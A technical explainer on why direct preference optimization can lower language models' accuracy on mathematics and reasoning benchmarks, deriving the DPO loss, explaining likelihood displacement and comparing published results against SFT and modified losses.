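# Why standard direct preference optimization degrades reasoning accuracy

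## How DPO trains a model on pairs of solutions

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair labeled as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF first trains a separate model to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs neither the scoring model nor the reinforcement learning. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert dates DPO's spread to fall 2023, when developers had worked out suitable data and settings for it.

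DPO has often made models less accurate at mathematics and logic, or no more accurate than ordinary training on the correct solutions would have, even as the loss it minimizes kept falling. Most explanations start from the formula for that loss and from how developers build the pairs.

### The probability of a whole solution

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Its probability for a whole solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is the product of the probabilities of the solution's tokens, each conditional on the problem and on the tokens already written:

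$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

The probability of a solution is the product of its token probabilities, which is tiny when there are hundreds of tokens, so researchers work with its natural logarithm, the log-likelihood, which is a sum over tokens. If a 100-token solution has a log-likelihood of −40, the average token contributes −0.4, a probability of about 0.67, but the full solution has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. Any particular long solution is this improbable even under a model that nearly always solves the problem, because the same reasoning can be worded in a vast number of ways.

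Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given answers token by token. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for a single answer is the negative of the log-likelihood:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. The loss falls only when the answer in the data becomes more likely. It has no term for wrong answers, so developers cannot use SFT to directly train a model to avoid a particular solution. Preference training usually starts from a model that has already gone through SFT, sometimes on the same answers that the preference data marks as better.

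### Where the pairs come from

Each item of preference data has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For chat assistants, the labels come from human or AI raters. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) gathered 63,967 instructions and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the four answers side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A common way to turn such ratings into pairs is to take the best-rated answer as chosen and a random one of the others as rejected. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) criticize this method for discarding information in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*.

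Mathematics allows a cheaper label, since a program can compare a final answer with the known one. Two benchmarks recur in this literature, and both work this way:

- GSM8K, which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced, tests grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.
- MATH, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, tests high-school competition problems in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty.

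In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built pairs from GSM8K training problems. For each problem, they sampled 30 solutions from the model they were about to train. They sorted the solutions into correct and incorrect pools by exact match of the final answer, and added the human-written solution to the correct pool so that it was never empty. They dropped problems with no incorrect solutions and drew ten pairs for each remaining problem, taking one solution from each pool. Roughly 7,500 problems gave them 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per round. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a similar scheme with random draws from the two pools, but replaced exact match with a program that accepts equivalent forms, such as 1/2 for 2/4.

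These labels depend only on the final answer, so the steps go unchecked. Cobbe and colleagues had already pointed out that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. A rejected solution can also be sound until one slip near the end. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge from before-and-after screenshots whether an action in a graphical interface worked. It still pairs responses by final verdict alone, and notes that a correct verdict does not guarantee a correct explanation.

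Pairs also differ in where their answers come from. On-policy pairs are sampled from the model being trained, while off-policy pairs come from other models or from people. The UltraFeedback answers are off-policy for a developer training a new model, while those of Pang and colleagues are on-policy apart from the added human solutions. The distinction is a matter of degree, because earlier samples become less representative of the model with each update. Lanchantin and colleagues control this by setting how many updates pass between refreshes of the sampling model. Training is online if the sampling model is refreshed after every update and offline if it is never refreshed. DPO can be used at either extreme because its loss does not depend on where the answers came from.

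### From rewards to a loss

DPO starts from the same optimization problem as RLHF. Suppose a reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good each answer is. RLHF looks for the model $\pi$ that earns a high average reward without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

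The KL divergence measures how far the new model's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and the positive number $\beta$ sets the price of moving. This problem has an exact solution. The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities again sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

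Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation also works in the other direction. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The link to pairs is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons. If answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, it puts the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ at

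$$\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and a lead of 1.8 gives about 0.86. Only the difference between the two rewards enters. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels.

What remains is computable from two models. The implicit reward of an answer is $\beta$ times the log of the ratio between its probability under the model in training and its probability under the reference model, which is the same as $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

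$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The margin $m$ is the implicit reward of the chosen solution $y_c$ minus that of the rejected solution $y_r$. The DPO loss for one pair is the negative log of the Bradley-Terry probability that the label is right:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \hat r_\theta(x,y_c) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_r)$$

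Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs. Chen and colleagues observe that this amounts to a two-way classification task, identifying the preferred answer in each pair. The developer doesn't train a reward model, because the language model's own probabilities take its place.

DPO measures implicit rewards relative to the reference model. At the start of training, the trained model and the reference model are identical, so every implicit reward and every margin is zero, and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.693. Any advantage the reference model already gave the correct solution over the wrong one does not count towards the margin. A positive margin means only that the chosen solution has become more likely relative to the rejected one since training began, and the rejected solution may still be the more likely of the two.

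$\beta$ sets how large a relative shift in log-likelihood a given margin requires. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the value Pang and colleagues chose for GSM8K, a margin of 1.8 requires a shift of 18 units, while with $\beta$ at 0.5 it requires 3.6. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference. The best setting depends on the model and the data, according to Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

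### What one training step does

Training changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, which is the opposite of the gradient. For a single pair the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, \big[g_c - g_r\big]$$

where $g_c$ is the gradient of the chosen solution's log-likelihood, the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises it fastest, and $g_r$ is the same for the rejected solution.

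The first term in the brackets is, up to scale, an SFT step on the chosen solution. The second term, which researchers often call the negative gradient, is a reversed SFT step on the rejected solution and lowers that solution's probability. Both terms update the same parameters, so each also affects the other solution. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement.

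The factor $\sigma(-m)$ sets the size of the step. It is 0.5 at the start, about 0.88 at a margin of −2, about 0.14 at a margin of 1.8 and about 0.02 at a margin of 4. Pairs that the model gets badly wrong therefore contribute most to the update, and pairs with a large positive margin contribute little, though the factor never reaches zero. Because the factor multiplies both terms equally, DPO has no separate way to weaken the push on the rejected solution once that solution has become rare, or to strengthen the push on the chosen solution when its probability starts to fall.

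### A falling loss and a less likely correct solution

To see what the loss permits, suppose a pair contains a correct and a wrong solution to the same problem, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the following log-likelihoods before and after training.

| | Correct (chosen) | Wrong (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood under the reference model | −40 | −42 |
| Log-likelihood after training | −55 | −75 |
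| Change | −15 | −33 |
| Implicit reward | −1.5 | −3.3 |

The margin is −1.5 − (−3.3) = 1.8, and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to about 0.153. The model now classifies this pair better, with 86 percent confidence in the right label instead of 50 percent. But its probability of writing the correct solution has dropped by a factor of $e^{15}$, about 3.3 million. The margin grew only because the probability of the wrong solution dropped even more, by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁴. The margin and the loss would have been exactly the same if training had raised the log-probability of the correct solution to −37 and lowered that of the wrong one to −57.

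The factor of 3.3 million corresponds to a much smaller change per token. If the correct solution has 100 tokens, its average token has gone from a probability of about 0.67 to about 0.58, and these small losses multiply over the full text. A large loss at a few tokens could produce the same total, so the log-likelihood of the whole solution doesn't show whether the loss is spread across many tokens or concentrated in a few.

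Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, used the term likelihood displacement for this outcome, in which the log-likelihood of the chosen answers falls along with the preference loss. Their formal definition averages the change in log-likelihood from before to after preference training over the dataset, so displacement can occur even if some chosen answers become more likely. They also apply the term to a single pair, as in the calculation above. For one pair under the DPO loss, displacement implies that the log-likelihood of the rejected answer has fallen further than that of the chosen one, since otherwise the margin could not have grown.

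The terminology is not fully settled. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses the term as Razin and colleagues do, while *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) calls a fall in both answers' probabilities "absolute drift". *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" to mean that both probabilities tend to go to zero, which is a stronger condition than a decline.

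Probabilities over all possible answers sum to one, so any probability the chosen solution loses must go to other answers. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign when the answers that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are substantially worse. In mathematics, displacement would be benign if probability moved to other correct derivations, perhaps the same argument in different words, and catastrophic if it moved to solutions that end in a wrong number. GSM8K and MATH score only the final answer, so a model's accuracy on them depends on the combined probability of all the solutions that reach the right result. A single training solution contributes very little to that total.

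## Accuracy lost when DPO is trained on correct and incorrect solutions

A falling likelihood for the training solutions need not lower accuracy, so researchers have to test the model on the same problems before and after DPO. Their results range from modest gains to a loss of 61 percentage points on GSM8K. Some of that spread comes from the choice of comparison, because papers use "degrades" in three senses:

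- **Below the starting model.** The developer would have done better to skip DPO altogether.
- **Below SFT on the same correct solutions.** The model may have improved, but the developer would have gained more by ignoring the wrong solutions.
- **Below a modified loss on the same pairs.** A better loss exists, but DPO may still beat both the starting model and SFT.

DPO can improve on the starting model and still be less accurate than SFT. This happened in the GSM8K experiment by Pang and colleagues, where DPO also fell short of a modified loss. But when the starting model has already gone through SFT on the chosen solutions, a fall below the starting model is also a fall below SFT.

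### The UltraInteract experiments

Two studies from 2024 ran DPO on UltraInteract, a dataset of mathematics, coding and logic problems that GPT-3.5 Turbo had failed to solve. Yuan, Cui and colleagues (2024) introduced the dataset in *Advancing LLM Reasoning Generalists with Preference Trees*. It has about 86,000 problems and 220,000 pairs of a correct and an incorrect response. The correct responses come mostly from GPT-3.5 Turbo, sampled repeatedly. Where that failed, the developers used GPT-4 models, and for the hardest problems they showed the generator a reference solution. The incorrect responses come from four randomly chosen open models. After an incorrect response, a Python interpreter and a GPT-4 critic gave feedback for another attempt, up to five turns in all. As a result, many pairs contain a multi-turn exchange.

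These pairs are off-policy for the models in both studies, and the two responses in a pair usually come from different models. The trained model could therefore widen the margin by favoring the GPT models' style over the open models' style, without getting better at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones. The training mix also included 340,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback, about 61 percent of the total. Both studies used one pass over the data, a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

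Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter (7B) Mistral model and the larger Mixtral-8x7B. They first fine-tuned the larger model on UltraInteract's correct solutions, but for the 7B model they used an existing fine-tuned model without this step. They compared DPO with noise contrastive alignment (NCA), a loss that fixes each solution's reward separately, not just the difference between two solutions' rewards. In the table below, GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, SVAMP and ASDiv are elementary word problems, and HumanEval tests coding.

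| Accuracy (%) | 7B before | 7B, DPO | 7B, NCA | 8x7B before | 8x7B, DPO | 8x7B, NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight benchmarks | 24.5 | 25.5 | 35.7 | 56.3 | 50.1 | 57.9 |
| MATH | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.7 | 40.1 | 35.3 | 41.6 |
| GSM-Plus | 28.5 | 12.1 | 32.3 | 57.6 | 55.8 | 61.5 |
| SVAMP | 26.9 | 34.1 | 65.3 | 85.9 | 67.3 | 86.8 |
| ASDiv | 35.8 | 46.1 | 74.3 | 87.5 | 75.7 | 86.9 |
| HumanEval | 28.1 | 31.7 | 26.8 | 61.0 | 47.6 | 62.8 |

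The larger model lost accuracy on six of the eight benchmarks. Its biggest loss was 18.6 points on SVAMP, a set of easy problems of which it had been solving six out of seven. Since this model had already learned from the correct solutions, it ended below both SFT and its starting point.

DPO raised the 7B model's score on six benchmarks and lowered it on two, GSM-Plus and the coding benchmark LeetCode, without degrading the model overall. The result looks poor mainly in comparison with NCA, which raised the average score by eleven points using the same pairs.

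Chen and colleagues report no 7B model with SFT on the correct solutions, but a model from Yuan and colleagues allows a rough comparison. They fine-tuned the base version of Mistral-7B on UltraInteract's correct solutions plus some chat data, and it scored 32.6 on MATH and 82.2 on SVAMP. The 7B model of Chen and colleagues scored 6.4 and 34.1 after DPO. The comparison is inexact because the two models differ in their other training data and Yuan and colleagues reported the better of two answer formats for mathematics. The gap is still wide enough to suggest that the model learned far less from the correct solutions with DPO than it would have with SFT. NCA also scored well below SFT, so much of the gap is not specific to DPO.

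Yuan and colleagues then applied preference training to their own SFT model, Eurus-7B-SFT, and a 70B counterpart. Besides DPO and NCA, they tried Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which treats each solution as desirable or undesirable instead of comparing two.

| Accuracy (%) | 7B SFT | 7B, DPO | 7B, KTO | 7B, NCA | 70B SFT | 70B, KTO | 70B, NCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve benchmarks | 46.5 | 44.5 | 48.8 | 48.1 | 57.1 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
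| MATH | 32.6 | 28.3 | 33.2 | 34.2 | 40.6 | 41.3 | 41.7 |
| SVAMP | 82.2 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.6 | 86.3 | 90.4 | 89.5 |
| LeetCode | 20.0 | 8.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 | 33.3 | 26.1 | 33.3 |
| Multi-turn mathematics | 28.4 | 32.4 | 43.6 | 38.7 | 40.4 | 49.8 | 39.6 |

DPO lowered eight of the twelve scores for the 7B model. The largest drop was on LeetCode, but KTO and NCA lowered that score too, so the DPO loss can't be the only cause. Multi-turn mathematics, where the model gets feedback and tries again, improved under all three losses. Yuan and colleagues attribute this gain partly to the preference data, which included full multi-turn exchanges, while the SFT data had only single-turn solutions.

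The 70B model has no DPO column because training failed, with rewards heading towards minus infinity. The failure is evidence of instability at one particular setting, but it does not measure how accurate a stable DPO run would have been.

### The reward of the chosen solutions

To find out why DPO did worse, Yuan and colleagues plotted the implicit rewards while training the 7B model with DPO, KTO and NCA. Under all three losses, the reward of the rejected solutions fell and the margin between chosen and rejected solutions grew. The reward of the chosen solutions rose under KTO and NCA but dropped below zero under DPO, a case of likelihood displacement. Chen and colleagues also found that the likelihood of preferred responses fell under DPO and rose under NCA.

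At the last training step, the reward of the chosen solutions was highest for KTO, then NCA, then DPO. Average accuracy followed the same order, at 48.8, 48.1 and 44.5. Yuan and colleagues infer that raising the reward of the chosen solutions is especially useful for reasoning. They argue that a chat prompt has many acceptable answers, whereas a reasoning problem has far fewer correct answers than incorrect ones.

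The ranking is weak support for this because it compares only three losses on one model, and three losses would fall into the same order by chance one time in six. The order also depends on which benchmarks are averaged. Over the five single-turn mathematics benchmarks, NCA averages 56.0, KTO 55.6, the SFT model 54.2 and DPO 52.5, which reverses the order of NCA and KTO. DPO comes last in both averages, below the model it started from.

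### Later results

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) report the largest losses in *Full-Step-DPO*. They tested DPO on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all already trained with SFT on synthetic mathematics solutions.

| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K before | GSM8K, DPO | MATH before | MATH, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 70.7 | 28.2 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 78.5 | 62.3 | 32.6 | 23.4 |
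| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 86.4 | 87.3 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 88.3 | 27.3 | 53.9 | 20.0 |

The Qwen2 model also fell from 33.0 to 8.8 on questions from China's 2023 college entrance examination. Its other drop, from almost nine problems in ten to about one in four, looks more like a failed training run, as with the 70B model above, than slightly worse reasoning. The DeepSeekMath model was not harmed. Xu and colleagues report one $\beta$ (0.05) and one learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁷) for their preference training, so differences between the models mattered a great deal.

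Xu and colleagues also tested Step-DPO, which applies the ordinary DPO loss to single steps. The prompt includes the correct steps so far, and the pair consists of a correct next step and the first wrong one. All four models stayed within two points of their starting accuracy on GSM8K and MATH. The DPO loss is therefore not enough by itself to ruin the accuracy of a model like Qwen2-7B-SFT, and the choice of pairs or settings must contribute. The comparison can't separate the effects of pairs and settings, because for the Qwen2 and DeepSeekMath models they used checkpoints that Step-DPO's developers had trained and released.

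The effect can be slight on smaller and newer models. Lu, Zhu and Yu (2025), in *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models*, trained three 1.5B models from the Qwen2.5 family on random pairs of solutions labeled only by final answer. The solutions came from a 7B model, so the pairs were off-policy. Averaged over five random seeds, MATH accuracy fell by 0.8 to 1.1 points and GSM8K accuracy rose by 0.6 to 0.8. Each MATH drop was one to two times the standard deviation across seeds, so none is convincing alone, though accuracy fell in all three models.

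Lu and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to labels assigned without checking the steps, which they expect to mislead more often on MATH than on the simpler GSM8K problems. When they used a program that scores six types of error to select and weight the training pairs, all three models gained 1.5 to 1.9 points on MATH. This fits their explanation, but because they changed both the pairs and the weights, the experiment does not show that a modified loss beats DPO on the same data.

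### Preference for short solutions

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ChainPrune*, report a decline in accuracy in models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. They wanted more concise output from two such models, 7B and 1.5B Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. For each of 9,967 MATH problems they sampled 16 solutions from the model itself, so the preference pairs are on-policy. One of their baselines selects pairs with a recipe from the Kimi k1.5 project. The chosen solution is the shortest correct one, and the rejected solution is either a correct one at least 1.5 times as long or an incorrect one that is also longer.

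This experiment covers all three comparisons, because Pan and colleagues also ran SFT on the same chosen solutions and added an NLL term, which directly raises the probability of the chosen solution, to the DPO loss on the same pairs. For the 7B model the accuracies were:

| Accuracy (%) | Before | SFT | DPO | DPO with NLL term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.8 | 54.4 | 51.3 | 55.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 38.3 | – |
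| AMC 2023 | 90.5 | 92.2 | 86.9 | – |
| MATH500 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 90.4 | 92.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | 31.3 | 33.4 | 17.0 | – |

The AIME and AMC are American mathematics competitions, MATH500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, and LiveCodeBench tests programming. DPO scored lower than both the starting model and SFT on all five benchmarks, and lower than the version with the NLL term on the two where Pan and colleagues tested it. Accuracy fell most in programming, although all the training problems were mathematical.

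Shorter solutions alone do not explain why the model lost accuracy, at least on mathematics. With the NLL term, the model was more accurate than under plain DPO, even though its correct solutions to MATH500 were shorter, averaging 2,373 tokens rather than 2,777.

Pan and colleagues attribute the decline in accuracy to DPO making both solutions in a pair less likely. They tracked 1,000 pairs during training and found that both solutions became less likely in 75.4 percent of them and both became more likely in 21.2 percent. The chosen solution became more likely and the rejected one less likely in only 3.4 percent.

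DPO did not consistently harm the 1.5B model, although the same recipe harmed the larger model by every available comparison. It lowered the 1.5B model's AIME 2024 score from 31.0 to 30.2, raised its AIME 2025 and AMC scores by about two points each and left its LiveCodeBench score unchanged. On all four benchmarks, the 1.5B model scored higher after DPO than after SFT on the chosen solutions.

### Shared designs and their limits

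Each entry in the table below is DPO's accuracy minus the alternative's, in percentage points. A dash means the study has no clean comparison of that kind. Xu and colleagues propose a modified loss, but it uses a separately trained model that scores every step, so its advantage could come from that extra information.

| Study and model | Against the starting model | Against SFT on the same correct solutions | Against a modified loss on the same pairs |
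|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 7B, average of eight | +1.0 | – | −10.2 |
| Chen and colleagues, 8x7B, average of eight | −6.2 | −6.2 | −7.8 |
| Yuan and colleagues, 7B, average of twelve | −2.0 | −2.0 | −3.6 (NCA), −4.3 (KTO) |
| Xu and colleagues, four models, MATH | −33.9 to 0 | – | – |
| Lu and colleagues, three models, MATH | −1.1 to −0.8 | – | – |
| Pan and colleagues, 7B, AIME 2024 | −3.5 | −3.1 | −4.6 |
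| Pan and colleagues, 1.5B, AIME 2024 | −0.8 | +2.7 | – |

The most consistent finding is that DPO performs worse than modified losses, but few studies ran that comparison. The first three rows are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the two UltraInteract studies share two authors, the preference data and the training recipe, which makes them close to a single experiment on several models.

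Off-policy pairs may contribute to the loss, since both UltraInteract studies and Lu and colleagues used them. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) offers some support. It compares two sets of about 70,000 pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions, one sampled from Qwen3 base models of 4B to 14B and the other from a policy distilled from a 235B model. Training on the small-model pairs raised the 4B model's likelihood of chosen solutions and lowered that of rejected ones, as intended. After identical SFT and reinforcement learning, its F1 score was 4.9 points higher than that of the version trained on the other pairs, and the gain for an 8B model was 2.2 points. These scores do not measure accuracy straight after DPO, however. Off-policy data is also not necessary for the decline, because it occurred in Pan and colleagues' 7B model with pairs that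 the model had written itself.

The learning rate does not separate the good results from the bad either. Both UltraInteract studies and Xu and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷, while Pan and colleagues used a rate ten times as high, and accuracy fell at both rates. These studies did not search for the best DPO settings on reasoning data. The UltraInteract experiments used the same $\beta$ and learning rate for every loss, which favors losses that tolerate a wider range of settings. In their chat experiments, Chen and colleagues found that DPO could collapse at some settings where NCA did not. The shared settings may therefore have understated what DPO could do on UltraInteract, but these runs don't show by how much. Most of these papers also use DPO as a baseline for their own method, which gives the researchers little reason to tune it.

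In some recent studies, DPO did not lower accuracy. In *Less is More Tokens* (2025), models trained with DPO matched or beat their base models on text problems and on problems with images. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to reason with a solver for logical formulas, found that DPO outperformed SFT at 4B, 9B and 27B. The difference in problems solved was small. At 4B, both versions solved the same 7,213 problems at least once, while DPO alone solved another 25 and SFT alone another 8. At 27B, DPO raised the share of problems solved in all four attempts by 1.2 points. DPO therefore does not always lower reasoning accuracy, and the losses described above are specific to particular combinations of model, pairs and settings.

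## Accuracy lost when DPO is trained on general chat preferences

When developers train a chat assistant with DPO, the preference pairs usually record which of two answers is more helpful, more truthful or better written, and most pairs have nothing to do with mathematics. Some of these models solve fewer grade-school word problems after DPO, while others trained on much the same data solve as many or more.

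### GSM8K scores before and after

*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained its Tülu 2 models with DPO for three passes over UltraFeedback. *SimPO* (Meng and colleagues, 2024) ran DPO as a baseline for its own loss, also called SimPO, which drops the reference model and scores each answer by its average log-likelihood per token. The paper put two base models through SFT on chat data and then through DPO on UltraFeedback's off-policy pairs. For two finished chat models, marked "Instruct" below, it sampled new answers to the same prompts from each model and ranked them with a separate reward model. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) later reused the base-model recipe.

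| Study | Model | Pairs | β | Learning rate | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K after DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ivison and colleagues | Tülu 2 7B | UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 34.0 | 34.5 |
| | Tülu 2 13B | UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 46.0 | 49.5 |
| | Tülu 2 70B | UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 73.0 | 71.5 |
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral-7B base | UltraFeedback | 0.01 to 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 28.1 | 21.8 |
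| | Llama-3-8B base | UltraFeedback | same range | same range | 46.3 | 38.7 |
| | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Own answers | same range | same range | 40.5 | 40.3 |
| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Own answers | same range | same range | 68.7 | 49.8 |
| | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Own answers, better reward model | same range | same range | 68.7 | 54.5 |
| Qu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B base | UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 49.2 | 55.0 |
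| | Qwen3-8B base | UltraFeedback | 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 82.2 | 84.5 |

Meng and colleagues searched these ranges for the best setting. The β for Tülu 2 comes from a follow-up paper, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024).

GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Four of the five losses in the rows from Meng and colleagues are much larger than that. The Tülu 2 scores are all multiples of half a point, as they would be on a sample of 200 problems. On a sample that size, the 70B model's decline would be three problems.

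The Llama-3-8B base model lost 7.7 points in Meng and colleagues' study but gained 5.8 in Qu and colleagues', which followed the same recipe with settings inside the range the first study had searched. The two groups trained from different SFT checkpoints, which may explain part of the gap, but differences in how they tested accuracy may explain more. Qu and colleagues also ran released SimPO checkpoints through their own evaluation and describe the results as highly similar, without giving figures. If they mean similar to their own models' scores, much of the loss came from how Meng and colleagues measured accuracy.

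*Unpacking DPO and PPO* gives further evidence that the outcome depends on the starting model. Its reasoning score averages GSM8K with BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult logic and language tasks. DPO on UltraFeedback raised this score from 47.8 to 50.9 for Tülu 2 13B but lowered it from 58.6 to 56.2 for a Llama 3 8B model with the same kind of SFT. Meng and colleagues also trained Gemma-2-9B-it, another finished chat model, on its own answers, and its score on a zero-shot version of GSM8K rose from 87.4 to 88.5.

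Broader preference data has given better results. For *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI combined UltraFeedback with instruction-following prompts, real user queries and prompts reused from SFT. The 8B model's dataset had about 271,000 pairs. Training used a length-normalized DPO loss, which divides each solution's log-ratio by the number of tokens in the solution. For a 300-token answer, the β of 5 used in training is therefore roughly equivalent to a β of 0.017 in standard DPO.

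| Tülu 3 model | Learning rate | GSM8K before (%) | GSM8K after (%) | MATH before (%) | MATH after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 76.2 | 84.3 | 31.5 | 42.0 |
| 70B | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.1 | 93.5 | 53.7 | 62.3 |
| 405B | – | 93.6 | 94.2 | 63.4 | 59.9 |

Only the largest model lost accuracy, and only on the harder benchmark. The later *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports gains from DPO, although further SFT on the chosen answers from the same preference pairs lowered every score.

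### Lost ability or unreadable answers

The usual few-shot GSM8K prompt contains several solved problems before the real question, each with its answer in a fixed form, such as after a row of hash marks. A strict scoring program accepts only a number in that form, so a chat model that solves the problem and then ends with a friendly sentence may get no credit, even though it has lost no mathematical ability.

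Researchers can separate the two kinds of failure in several ways:

- **Flexible extraction.** The program takes the last number anywhere in the response. If the score recovers, the model had been solving the problems and presenting the answers differently.
- **Zero-shot prompts.** The model gets only the question, in its own chat format. A loss that appears only with worked examples suggests that the model has stopped imitating them.
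- **Majority voting.** The model solves each problem many times and the most common final answer counts. If voting restores the old accuracy, the correct answer is still the model's most frequent one and DPO has only made single attempts less reliable. Voting can't help if the program fails to read any of the attempts, so it needs flexible extraction as well.

The published evidence on chat-trained models is mostly indirect. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) attributes a GSM8K drop in Mistral-7B partly to the required answer format, but the model had trained on a filtered version of UltraFeedback, so the format is not the only possible cause. The Tülu 2 follow-up used flexible extraction for GSM8K, and its 13B model gained. Its Llama 3 model still lost 2.4 points on the combined reasoning score. Format could partly explain that loss, because the BIG-Bench Hard scoring program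 searches for the phrase "So the answer is".

After Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the SimPO loss, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 68.7 to 55.7 with five examples in the prompt and from 78.5 to 57.4 with none. The drop was larger without examples, so a failure to imitate them cannot fully explain it.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the same model's zero-shot score fell from 61.7 to 54.9, but its five-shot score fell only from 67.1 to 66.5. The five-shot version compares the probabilities of the answer options, while the zero-shot version requires a written response. The model seems to have kept the knowledge but become worse at expressing it in writing. The same could be true of part of its loss in mathematics.

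*What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which SmolLM2, a 1.7B model, received 1.5 times the total weight change that SFT and DPO had made. Accuracy fell from 45 to 4 percent on 200 GSM8K problems, but only from 19 to 15 percent on 200 much harder MATH problems. The model had probably not forgotten grade-school arithmetic, since it could still solve most of the competition problems it had solved before. It had largely stopped following the prompt's layout, as the share of MATH responses that continued the few-shot pattern by starting another example fell from 22 to 1 percent. Because the enlarged change included SFT, this is evidence about overshooting in general and not about DPO alone.

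### Length and style

DPO on chat data often makes answers longer, because raters tend to prefer longer ones. Longer answers could reduce accuracy if they hit the limit on generated tokens or put other numbers after the result. Meng and colleagues also measured the average length of their models' answers on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark on which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a baseline's, so their runs allow a rough check of this explanation.

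| Model | Characters before | Characters after DPO | Change in GSM8K (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 914 | 1,477 | −6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B base | 1,082 | 1,585 | −7.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | −18.9 |

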